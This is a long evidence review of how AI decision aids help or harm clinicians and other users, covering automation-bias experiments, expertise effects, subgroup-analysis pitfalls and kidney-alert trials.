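As Sánchez describes the experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale of suspicion, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers chose the errors themselves, making the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Readers | Graded correctly, right suggestion | Graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Difference |
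|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | −56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | −36.8 points |

No real model produced the errors, so they weren't inherently more likely to fall on images that are hard for software. The table is therefore strong evidence that suggestions influence readers. It compares right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't measure harm. The researchers also made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a real system in clinical use would have.

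Training in AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received advice from a language model with serious errors planted in half the cases, and reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained physicians, so the course may still have reduced the harm. In another experiment, physicians were given the same wrong advice and told it came from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent. People may find it hard to reject plausible advice from any source.

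### Language-model trials that are harder to interpret

Other trials report what happens when a language model is wrong, but their figures are easy to misread. In a second part of their study, Yu, Chen and colleagues had 28 physicians diagnose five patients each, before and after seeing a model's ten suggestions. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, the odds that a physician's answer would fail to improve were 46 times as high as when the list included it (95% confidence interval 6 to 5,868). This figure doesn't measure harm alone, because it counts unchanged answers together with worse ones. Unchanged answers were likely in these cases, since a list without the correct diagnosis could hardly have improved anyone's answer.

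In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. All of them diagnosed the same 20 cases.

| Output | Change in accuracy (95% confidence interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
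| Five possible diagnoses, with short reasons | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Where the last column gives a range, its ends depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Radiologists seem to have deferred too readily to the list of five, perhaps because a list looks complete. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong on seven cases with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning, so the two formats did not contain the same errors. We also don't know how often radiologists without AI would have made the same wrong diagnoses. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step output no longer had a significant advantage.

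A trial reported in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found no harm. Forty-two orthopaedic physicians each diagnosed 40 written cases, then diagnosed them again on the same day with suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 1,680 pairs of diagnoses, 435 changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong.

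This is a counter-example, but a narrow one. The model's main diagnosis was wrong on only four of the 40 cases, so at most 168 of the pairs put a physician's correct answer at risk, and fewer if physicians had already got some of those cases wrong. The researchers had also warned the physicians that the suggestions might be incorrect. No answers changed for the worse, though chance alone should have spoiled a few if the physicians had judged the cases afresh. They probably remembered their first diagnoses and changed them only when a suggestion persuaded them.

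### What the person already knows

Nobody knows in advance whether advice is right, so a clinic can't use correctness to decide when to show it. But the AI's confidence and some of what the user knows are available in advance. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using the experiment that supplied the data on 140 radiologists discussed earlier.

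The radiologists judged chest X-rays with or without the AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI was not given. The AI was better than 78% of them at ranking images with a finding above images without one. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgement and the AI's probabilities would have been better than 86% of them, so each contained information that the other lacked.

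The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities around the heart. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved radiologists' own estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history did significantly improve it, reducing the average error by 4.0%. Since the experiment could detect an improvement that small, it would probably have detected a sizeable average benefit from the AI.

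The average effect hides gains on some cases and losses on others. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. This is good evidence that the AI harmed some cases, because the study randomized whether radiologists saw the predictions and grouped cases by the AI's prediction, not by how well the radiologists did. The experts who set the reference answers may have been unsure about the same images as the AI, but the pattern persisted when the analysis included only cases with a clear expert verdict.

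They also sorted cases by what the radiologist had estimated without AI. The AI helped when radiologists had been unsure and did harm when they had been confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because the same unaided estimates appear to serve both to sort the cases and as the baseline. Regression to the mean could therefore produce at least part of the pattern.

### How can people underuse an AI and still be harmed by it?

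Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses with a model of how people revise a probability. It uses odds instead of probabilities:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of a piece of evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. A perfect reasoner gives both sources full weight (b = d = 1) and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new. The model allows two errors. A person can give the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, so that b is smaller than d, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. A person can also ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, which is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe.

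Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's output alone would multiply those odds by 8, but the radiologist has already used most of that evidence, so what is new in it should only double them.

| How the radiologist uses the AI | Final probability |
|---|---|
| Full weight, allowing for overlap | 33% |
| Half weight, allowing for overlap | 26% |
| Half weight, ignoring overlap | 41% |
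| Full weight, ignoring overlap | 67% |

A radiologist whose only error is underweighting the AI adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues show that this error alone can't make decisions worse. However, the AI can worsen the decisions of a radiologist who ignores the overlap between its information and their own, even if they give it only half weight. For example, if they order a follow-up whenever they estimate the probability of disease to be above 40%, counting the shared information twice could push their estimate past that threshold and lead to a follow-up that the evidence doesn't justify.

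The model that best fits the data includes both errors. It implies that most cases would be better decided by a radiologist alone or by the AI alone than by a radiologist who sees the AI's output. This result is consistent with the studies of wrong advice, because people can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it in cases where they shouldn't.

A trial of GPT-4 that Sánchez reviews is also consistent with physicians giving a model's advice too little weight. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases with or without the model. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians would have scored much higher if they had relied on it more. But the trial didn't measure why they failed to benefit, and some may have asked the model poor questions.

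### Does the effect depend on the user's skill?

Wrong advice misled the inexperienced readers most in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found the same order among nine readers who examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had flagged something harmless, they rated the following numbers of readings as unremarkable:

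| Readers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Both studies classified readers by experience instead of by their scores in the experiment, so regression to the mean can't explain the difference. The comparison with unaided readings also shows that the AI made the inexperienced readers worse on these scans. But the 30 readings in each group probably came from only three people, so one or two suggestible readers could account for much of the result.

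This seems to be the reverse of the 2013 re-analysis, in which the best readers lost most. The two patterns can coexist, however, because skilled users also have less to gain from right advice. If e is the share of cases on which the AI is wrong, then:

average effect = (1 − e) × gain from right advice − e × loss from wrong advice

Suppose inexperienced readers are right 60% of the time unaided, 80% with correct advice and 20% with wrong advice. For very experienced readers, the figures are 75%, 82% and 46%. The unaided figures are invented, and the others are rounded from Dratsch and colleagues.

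| Share of advice that is wrong | Average effect, inexperienced | Average effect, very experienced |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +14 points | +3 points |
| 30% | +2 points | −4 points |

When 30% of its advice is wrong, the aid harms the experts on average and slightly helps the novices, even though each wrong suggestion harms a novice more than an expert. We therefore can't determine who is worse off overall by studying only who follows wrong advice.

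Evidence on how the benefit varies with skill is mixed. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a field study of 5,172 customer-support agents who used a generative AI assistant. Productivity rose by 15% on average. Less experienced and lower-skilled agents gained most, while the most experienced gained less and sometimes did lower-quality work.

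An agent's experience doesn't depend on luck during the study, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the finding about experience. It could more easily explain a finding that ranks agents by past output, unless researchers compare low-ranked agents with equally low-ranked ones who didn't have the assistant. The quality declines come closest in these studies to harm among skilled users, but they are occasional and accompany a productivity gain.

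The Spanish trial appears to show a much stronger pattern. Cusacovich and colleagues divided physicians and cases into quarters by unaided accuracy:

| Group | Change with the assistant (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Least accurate quarter of physicians | +34.8 points (19.5 to 51.6) |
| Most accurate quarter of physicians | −3.0 points (−14.6 to 8.4) |
| Hardest quarter of cases | +43.9 points (22.8 to 64.3) |
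| Easiest quarter of cases | −7.7 points (−16.3 to −0.6) |

The results for cases look like a crossing interaction (p < 0.001). But the researchers calculated both physicians' ability and cases' difficulty from the same unaided consultations they used as the baseline, so regression to the mean could account for much of the pattern. The scores were also noisy, because on average only three unaided physicians saw each case, and each physician had only 5 to 13 unaided consultations. Cusacovich and colleagues present these results as hypotheses for further testing, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

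### Studies that found no difference between groups

Several studies found similar effects for different users, but most were too small to rule out important differences. Li and colleagues report gains of 26.6 points for physicians of intermediate seniority and 24.7 for senior ones. The test for a difference between the two groups gave p = 0.10, and they say they did not design the study to detect one.

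The correlation between each physician's first score and later gain was −0.01 among the 27 intermediate physicians and −0.45 among the 15 senior ones. In groups this small, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.38 for the intermediate physicians or 0.51 for the senior ones to be statistically significant. The data therefore don't rule out a moderate tendency for weaker physicians to gain more.

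Yu, Chen and colleagues found significant improvements among physicians who didn't specialise in blood diseases, but not among those who did. This doesn't establish that the benefits differed. Each of the four groups had only seven physicians and 35 diagnoses, and the specialists' high starting scores left little room to improve.

Spitzer and colleagues found broadly similar results for radiologists with more and less experience. Their overall estimate for step-by-step reasoning has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a comparison between two equal halves of the radiologists would have a margin of about 14. The study would have a good chance of detecting a true difference only if it were roughly 20 points or more, so it could easily miss a smaller but still important one.

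Yu, Moehring and colleagues found no reliable link between skill and benefit in their much larger test, although Martin's reanalysis suggests a modest one. These results don't support a general rule that aids harm experts or that experts are safe from harm.

### Does the kind of task matter?

Sánchez concludes that AI helps clinicians with narrow detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. The evidence on detection is strong. Besides the Swedish screening trial, Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, in which clinicians found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. A clinician can check a highlighted spot quickly, but checking a proposed diagnosis can take as much thought as making one.

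The second half depends mainly on the trial of GPT-4 with 50 physicians, and the newer trials are evidence against that half. Cusacovich and colleagues found a clear average gain in open-ended consultations, and Spitzer and colleagues found one with step-by-step explanations. The comparison groups may explain part of the difference. In the GPT-4 trial, physicians without the model could use their usual reference material, while Cusacovich and colleagues banned outside help in both conditions.

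The best-known example of AI slowing people down comes from software development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. Lobentanzer reports that the developers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster but took 19% longer with them. The tools write code as well as give advice, and METR measured time, so the trial doesn't show whether they made developers' decisions worse. METR published the trial in July 2025, and coding tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is a poor guide to how they affect speed now.

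In another trial that Lobentanzer reviews, freelance developers completed a standard programming task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Lobentanzer attributes the difference between the trials to the complexity of the tasks. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in the tools, the developers and how well the developers knew the code. In the trial with freelancers, less experienced developers benefited more, so skill could also explain some of the difference.

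Comparing tasks done by the same person avoids some of these problems. The customer-support study did this and found that agents gained more on problems they rarely encountered. A problem that is rare for one agent may be common across a whole company, so an assistant could have plenty of examples to learn from. By contrast, language models do badly on some rare diseases, perhaps because a disease that is rare everywhere gives both physicians and models few examples to learn from. An aid may therefore be most useful on cases that its user rarely sees but that are common in its training data.

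Users' impressions are a poor way to find the tasks on which an aid does harm. After finishing their work, the developers in METR's trial still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Lobentanzer also describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI to write their notes. Although 86.5% thought they were spending less time on notes, their impressions had no overall relationship to the measured change. In the nursing study, participants didn't reliably recognise wrong predictions.

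An aid could affect cases in which nobody uses it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The endoscopists may have lost skill, but the introduction of AI was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the season could also explain the drop.

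### The most consistent source of variation

In these studies, the most reliable predictor of whether an aid helps or harms is whether its advice is right. Nursing students, radiologists and family physicians all did worse when the advice was wrong, whether the errors occurred naturally or were planted. Several studies compared the same cases with and without the aid, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain all the harm. The size of the harm is much less certain, because many experiments used few cases or an unrealistic share of errors.

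The AI's confidence is more useful for deciding when to show its advice than user skill or type of task, which have less consistent effects. However, the evidence that uncertain predictions do harm comes mainly from one large experiment. Experience seems to protect people from some wrong advice, but experienced people also have less to gain from right advice, so the same aid could help either novices or experts more, depending on how often it is wrong.

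## What would confirm a harmful pattern, and what can be done before then?

Many of the patterns described so far, including the loss among the best mammogram readers, are exploratory. A hospital that uses an aid still has to decide how strongly to believe such a pattern and what to do until it is known to be real or not.

### Why patterns found by searching often fail

One reason is that an analyst can try many groupings. In *14th Annual University of Pennsylvania Conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* (2023), Roes and Wittes discuss a trial of blood-pressure treatment in 4,736 older people. Robert Byington split each continuous variable at its median, then calculated the treatment's effect on strokes within every category of every recorded variable. Even if an aid affects everyone equally, 20 independent tests at the 5% level, one for each of 20 variables, have a 64% chance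 of at least one false alarm. Combining those variables two at a time gives the analyst another 190 pairs to try.

Researchers can also choose where to set thresholds, and these choices are harder for an outsider to count. The research-methods blog Data Colada caricatures a researcher who gets p = 0.14, then splits the participants by their fathers' ages and gets p = 0.048. Povyakalo and colleagues could have divided their 50 readers at any of 49 points, and they chose one after looking at the map.

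Searching also exaggerates the effects it finds, even real ones. Suppose an aid raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on average, and by 5 points more in one group than in another. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has a standard error of about 3.6 points for that effect and 7.1 points for the difference between the groups. The measured difference must then reach about 14 points, almost three times its true size, to be statistically significant.

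That happens only about 10% of the time. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) reports a simulation with the same proportions, in which the significant estimates averaged more than three times the true effect. Here they would average about 17 points, and about 4% of them would point in the wrong direction.

The mammography result could easily be exaggerated in this way. The loss of 14.5 points among the six best readers has a standard error of about 5.7, so only a loss of at least 11 points would have been significant. If the true loss were 5 points, a study of this size would produce a significant result about one time in seven, and those significant estimates would average about 14 points. This problem is separate from regression to the mean, which could produce an apparent loss even if the true loss were zero.

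### How have subgroup claims in medicine fared?

In one set of 64 randomised medical trials, the abstracts contained 117 claims about subgroups. A statistically significant interaction supported only 46 of them. The researchers had specified 13 of those 46 in advance, and had adjusted one for multiple testing. Later trials or meta-analyses tested only five of the 46, and none found a significant difference between the subgroups.

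Five retests are few, but they are still informative. If half of such claims were true and retests always detected a true one, all five would fail only about 3% of the time. Real retests sometimes miss true differences, though, so some of the five claims may have been correct.

Many claims that an effect differs between groups lack statistical support even before anyone retests them. *Evaluation of reported claims of sex-based differences in treatment effects across meta-analyses* examined 115 claims that a treatment works differently in men and women, and found statistical support for 27. For another 39, the test for a difference between the sexes was not significant. In 29 of those 39, the writers had relied on finding a significant effect in one sex and not in the other, which doesn't test whether the two effects differ.

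One example among computer aids is the electronic alert that many hospitals use to warn doctors when a patient has acute kidney injury, an abrupt decline in kidney function. The first randomised trial of these alerts, published in 2015, found no average benefit. According to *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a later analysis of the trial's data used uplift modelling, which predicts who gains from a treatment, and picked out older patients, women and people with lower initial creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function.

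A later, larger trial, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), found largely similar effects across subgroups chosen in advance by age, sex and initial creatinine. The analysis took one feature at a time, so it doesn't rule out the uplift model's prediction, which combines several. But it gives a hospital little reason to show the alerts only for certain patients.

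### How credible is a claim that nobody has retested?

Most claims are never retested, so people need another way to grade them. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, present a questionnaire for this called ICEMAN. They collected 36 possible criteria from 150 publications, narrowed them down with a panel of experts, and tested drafts with 17 potential users. The version for single trials has five main questions, which the table applies to the 2013 re-analysis.

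| ICEMAN question | The loss among the best mammogram readers |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | No. They call the loss on difficult cancers unexpected. |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | In part. Earlier experiments suggested that wrong prompts mislead readers, but not that the best readers suffer most. |
| Does a test for interaction make chance unlikely? | The two headline results differ by 16.1 points, which gives p ≈ 0.005 without any correction. |
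| Did they test few features, or allow for the number? | They used only two features, but chose the equations from ten candidate terms and made no correction. |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut points? | No. They took both lines from the map. |

The third answer looks strongest only if regression to the mean is ignored. If the best readers' lead on hard cancers was entirely luck, the p-value rises to about 0.3. ICEMAN also states that it may not suit features measured after randomisation, and the skill scores here came from the trial's own readings.

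At the end, the user places the claim in one of four bands, which correspond roughly to a probability below 25%, 25–50%, 51–75% or above 75% that the difference exists. The mammography claim belongs in one of the lower two. ICEMAN grades only claims that a difference exists, so a low rating doesn't mean that the aid was safe for skilled readers. A claim of no difference would need its own evidence.

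The probabilities are expert judgements. Schandelmaier and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary, and the experts disagreed about the p-value thresholds. Checking the bands would require many retested claims, and Schandelmaier and colleagues doubt there will ever be enough.

### How much data would a test need?

The calculation starts with a balanced study of N independent readings. Half the readings use the aid, and each half is split equally between groups A and B. Each decision is scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and σ is the standard deviation of a single score. When 80% of decisions are right, σ is 0.4.

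The average effect compares two sets of N/2 readings. The interaction is the effect in group A minus the effect in group B, so it involves four sets of N/4 readings. Their standard errors are:

- average effect: √[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N
- interaction: √[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice that of the average effect, so detecting an interaction r times the size of the average effect takes 4/r² times as many readings. When the interaction is half the size of the average effect, this gives the factor of 16 mentioned earlier. The last column below gives the number of readings needed for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction when about 80% of decisions are right. Detecting an average effect of 10 points takes about 500 readings.

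| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Average effect | Interaction | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +12.5 points | +7.5 points | +10 points | 5 points | 8,000 |
| +15 | +5 | +10 | 10 | 2,000 |
| +20 | 0 | +10 | 20 | 500 |
| +10 | −10 | 0 | 20 | 500 |

Gelman presents the factor of 16 as a sensible default for treatments whose effects vary moderately, and gives examples in which it falls to 4 or 1. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* classifies interactions by whether the effect reverses, disappears or weakens in the second group. Data Colada calculates that if 100 people are enough to detect an effect, it takes 800 to show that the effect is 70% smaller under another condition. By the same arithmetic, showing that it completely reverses would take only 100.

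A large crossing interaction is therefore one of the easier patterns to confirm. The mammography pattern is harder to confirm because one of its groups is so small. The six best readers and 15 hard cancers gave about 90 pairs of readings. If the true loss is 5 points, a study would need about 900 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it, such as 12 skilled readers judging 76 hard cancers with and without the aid. A planner who assumed the published loss of 14.5 points would collect only about 110 pairs, and would probably find nothing significant even if there was a true loss of 5 points.

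### Kinds of confirmation, from weakest to strongest

| Test | What it guards against | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A held-out part of the same data | Fitting a pattern to chance results | Any bias in the design or the method of analysis |
| The same readers on new cases | A peculiarity of the original cases | A peculiarity of those readers |
| New readers and new cases, with groups and direction fixed in advance | Both of these, and a flexible choice of groups | The wrong explanation for a real difference |
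| An experiment that removes the suspected cause | The wrong explanation, if the researchers remove only that cause | Working conditions that differ from ordinary practice |

Holding out data takes little effort and uses the same principle as honest splitting in a causal forest. But an artefact can easily pass this test. If an analyst measures skill and the aid's effect on the same readings, regression to the mean will make the best readers appear to do worse with the aid in the held-out data too. The analyst must also set the data aside before looking at them, which is no longer possible for the mammography trial.

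Testing the original readers on new cases would solve that problem, because researchers could score each reader's skill from the old readings and measure the aid's effect from the new ones. This test needs the fewest resources of any that could have changed the conclusion about the 2013 result.

A stronger study would also recruit new readers and publish its plan before they started. In the plan, the researchers might predict that readers who score in the top eighth on a separate set of films will recall fewer hard cancers with the aid than without it, and that this change will be worse than the change among other readers. They would also specify how they will decide which cancers are hard, preferably from the judgements of a third set of readers. If the best readers then gained from the aid, nobody could save the claim by changing which readers count as the best or which cancers count as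 hard.

Even a successful replication wouldn't show why the harm occurs. One way to find out is to hide CAD prompts until the reader has searched the film and recorded a judgement. If early prompts cut the search short, hiding them should reduce missed cancers. Kunar's experiment, described earlier, found this reduction, and AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* reports a small study that also favoured hiding CAD findings at first.

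Hiding the prompts at first delays them, but it also makes the reader commit to a first answer and may give them more time with the image. An experiment could separate these effects by having a third group record a first answer with the prompts already visible. To test the mammography pattern, researchers would also have to predict that hiding the prompts helps the most skilled readers most.

### Did later studies confirm the mammography pattern?

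The experiment by Bin Zheng's team, described earlier, supports the general claim that missing or wrong prompts mislead readers. The 2004 experiments by Alberdi and colleagues, also described earlier, support it less firmly.

Patient Care, a medical news site, describes another study that compared doctors' readings with and without CAD. For cancers diagnosed within a year:

| Cancers | Found without CAD | Found with CAD | Change |
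|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the software | 82.7% | 83.1% | +0.4 points |
| Not marked | 37.4% | 30.1% | −7.3 points |

The difference between the two rows was statistically significant, and the study found a similar pattern for cancers diagnosed from 13 months to two years after the mammogram. In these figures, the harm is much larger than the benefit, so CAD would lower overall sensitivity whenever it failed to mark more than about 5% of the cancers.

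None of this evidence tests whether the best readers do worse with the aid while the others do better. Zheng's experiment had only seven radiologists. The 2004 experiments used different readers with and without CAD, so the readers who used CAD had no unaided scores on the same cases. The figures in Patient Care are broken down by whether the software marked the cancer, not by the doctor's skill.

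Studies of newer aids that compared users give the pattern little support. Thomas Dratsch told Inside Precision Medicine that the team had expected wrong AI suggestions to influence less experienced radiologists in particular, and the results described earlier matched that expectation. They don't directly contradict the 2013 result, because the experiment had no unaided condition. The study of 140 radiologists by Yu and colleagues found no reliable link between skill and benefit.

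None of these studies directly replicates the 2013 result. A direct replication would use CAD prompts on mammograms, measure readers' skill separately, and test the prediction that the prompts make the best readers worse at detecting hard cancers. The CAD literature is large and may contain such a test, but the split between readers is best treated as unconfirmed.

Repeating the original experiment exactly would also be of limited use now, because it tested software from about 2001 on printed films. Povyakalo and colleagues expected that effects might differ even for new releases of the same tool. Testing a current aid would be more useful, but it would test the broader idea that skilled readers lose most on difficult cases rather than the original finding.

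### When is the evidence strong enough to act?

A hospital that waits for confirmation usually keeps using the aid in the meantime. If the pattern is real, some patients will be worse off because of the delay. If it is a false alarm, acting on it takes a useful aid away. Let q be the probability that the pattern is real, H the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and F the benefit that acting would forfeit if it isn't. Acting is the better choice when

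q × H > (1 − q) × F, or equivalently q > F/(F + H)

Suppose the most skilled readers at a screening service see 400 cancers a year, 100 of them hard. If the harmful pattern is not real, the aid helps these readers find four more cancers. If it is real, the aid helps them find three more easy cancers but makes them miss five more hard ones, a net loss of two. Taking the aid away from them is worthwhile only if q, the probability that the pattern is real, is above 4/(4 + 2), or 67%.

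If the aid instead made them miss 14 hard cancers, the net loss would be 11, and the threshold would fall to 27%. The decision therefore depends heavily on the size of the harm. Searching for a harmful pattern tends to exaggerate that size, so a hospital should use a smaller figure than the exploratory analysis gave.

A precaution with very little downside is worth taking even when q is low. One is to record each reader's judgement before the aid's output appears, along with the output, the final decision and the eventual diagnosis. This takes some time, but it lets the hospital see in which kinds of case readers change a right judgement to a wrong one after seeing the output, and it provides new data for testing the pattern. Readers can go back to the old procedure at any time.

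Such a log can't show whether the safety-net effect described earlier has made readers' first judgements worse than they would be without an aid. Hiding the aid completely in a small random share of cases would reveal this. If the aid raises accuracy by one percentage point, hiding it in 5% of cases would mean one fewer correct decision in every 2,000 cases.

For rare conditions, though, evidence builds up slowly. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year might find 800 cancers, and only about 40 of them would fall in the hidden 5%. Several programmes would have to pool their results to learn anything about hard cancers within a reasonable time.

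Restricting the aid to certain users is a much bigger step. The hospital needs a reliable skill score for every reader, and it will misclassify some readers near the cutoff. It also can no longer collect evidence on whether the aid harms skilled readers, because none of them use it. A hospital that considers the evidence strong enough to restrict the aid could first withdraw it from a randomly chosen half of the skilled readers and compare them with the other half.

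### Kidney alerts: no average effect, but more deaths at two hospitals

The 2021 trial of kidney alerts shows how difficult these decisions can be. It covered 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For a random half, an alert appeared when a doctor or other prescriber opened the patient's record. The software also identified the other patients but showed no alert, so the two groups were comparable.

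Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% of the others had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The results for deaths differed sharply between hospitals. In this table, the figures for the teaching hospitals are the totals minus the figures for the non-teaching hospitals.

| Hospitals | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without alerts | Difference |
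|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | −1.0 point |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | +7.0 points |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) | 0 |

Taken at face value, the results mean that the alerts led to about 27 more deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals and about 28 fewer at the teaching hospitals, differences that nearly cancel out in the overall death rates.

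The evidence of harm is stronger than in the mammography re-analysis, but it is not conclusive. The difference between teaching and non-teaching hospitals has a p-value of 0.001 for deaths. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they chose this split after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, and multiplying the p-value by 31 to allow for that choice gives about 0.03. A test across all six hospitals, which doesn't depend on how they are grouped, gave p = 0.05.

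The gap doesn't seem to be due to an unusually healthy comparison group, because 8.6% of similar patients at the non-teaching hospitals had also died in the period before the trial. Differences between the patients might explain part of it, since adjusting for them reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 2.31). The researchers also tested whether extra intravenous fluids, medication changes, specialist consultations or the burden of other alerts could account for the deaths, and found no explanation.

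They describe the result as a hypothesis and consider it premature to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status, but they also conclude that the trial is evidence against introducing alerts that only provide information. These positions are compatible because the trial found no overall benefit. A hospital that does without the alerts therefore probably loses little, so even a modest probability of serious harm justifies caution. The argument is weaker for teaching hospitals, where the relative risk of death was 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) and the alerts may have helped.

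The trial's monitoring also had a weakness. Ethics boards had waived informed consent because they expected little risk from an alert. An independent board reviewed the trial's safety, but its analyses did not separate the hospitals, so it could easily miss a danger at two hospitals with 13% of the patients.

### Why nobody retested the harm at those hospitals

The next trial was meant to check for this danger. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, tested a more specific alert that prompted prescribers to reconsider three types of drug that can affect the kidneys. They planned separate interim analyses for the teaching and non-teaching hospitals. The first analysis, of the four teaching hospitals, showed no sign of harm, but the ethics board still refused to extend the trial to the two non-teaching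 hospitals.

The refusal protected patients at those hospitals from a possible risk, but it left the earlier result untested. Other health systems already use kidney alerts, and the trial could have helped them decide whether to continue. Even so, a good result at the two hospitals would not have been enough to show that the original alert was safe, because the new one gave different advice.

Among the 5,060 patients in the follow-up, the main outcome occurred in 23.1% with alerts and 25.3% without them, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.09). The effect again varied between hospitals (p = 0.03), although all four were teaching hospitals. If that variation is real, teaching status can't fully explain the first result.

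Pooling more trials doesn't settle the matter either. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no clear effect on mortality (relative risk 0.96, 0.89 to 1.03), but the results varied considerably between studies. Patients with alerts were less likely to get worse and more likely to receive dialysis, though the evidence on dialysis was of very low certainty. The analysis compared types of study and alert but not types of hospital, so it mainly provides a more precise average.

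A proper retest would be feasible. A trial would need about 2,400 patients at non-teaching hospitals, three times as many as in 2021, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 8.6% to 12.1%, half the rise observed. It would also need separate monitoring at each hospital and a rule for stopping early if deaths rose.

### Assigning cases to a person, an AI or both

Instead of restricting an aid by user, a hospital could divide up the cases, letting the AI decide some alone, leaving others to a person working without it, and having the two work together on the rest. The 2026 study by Agarwal and colleagues gives a reason to consider this, since their model of radiologists' behaviour implied that most cases would be better decided by the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

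In this invented example, the rule depends on the AI's confidence, and the last three columns give the percentages of right decisions:

| AI's output | Share of cases | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that the finding is absent | 60% | 90% | 96% | 94% |
| Uncertain | 30% | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| Confident that the finding is present | 10% | 75% | 80% | 86% |

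Showing the AI's output in every case gives an accuracy of 87.2%. Choosing the best option in each row raises it to 90.2%. Most of that gain comes from hiding the output when the AI is uncertain, which alone raises accuracy to 89.0%. This is also the safer change, because a person still examines every case and the hospital can easily reverse it. Letting the AI decide the first group by itself would add only 1.2 points, and nobody would look at 60% of the images.

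Choosing the best option in each row also brings back the problem of exaggerated estimates. Suppose all three options are equally good, with a true accuracy of 80%, and researchers estimate each from 100 separate cases. The best-looking option will appear, on average, about 3.4 percentage points better than it is, because they chose the highest of three noisy figures. They need new cases to find out how well the rule works.

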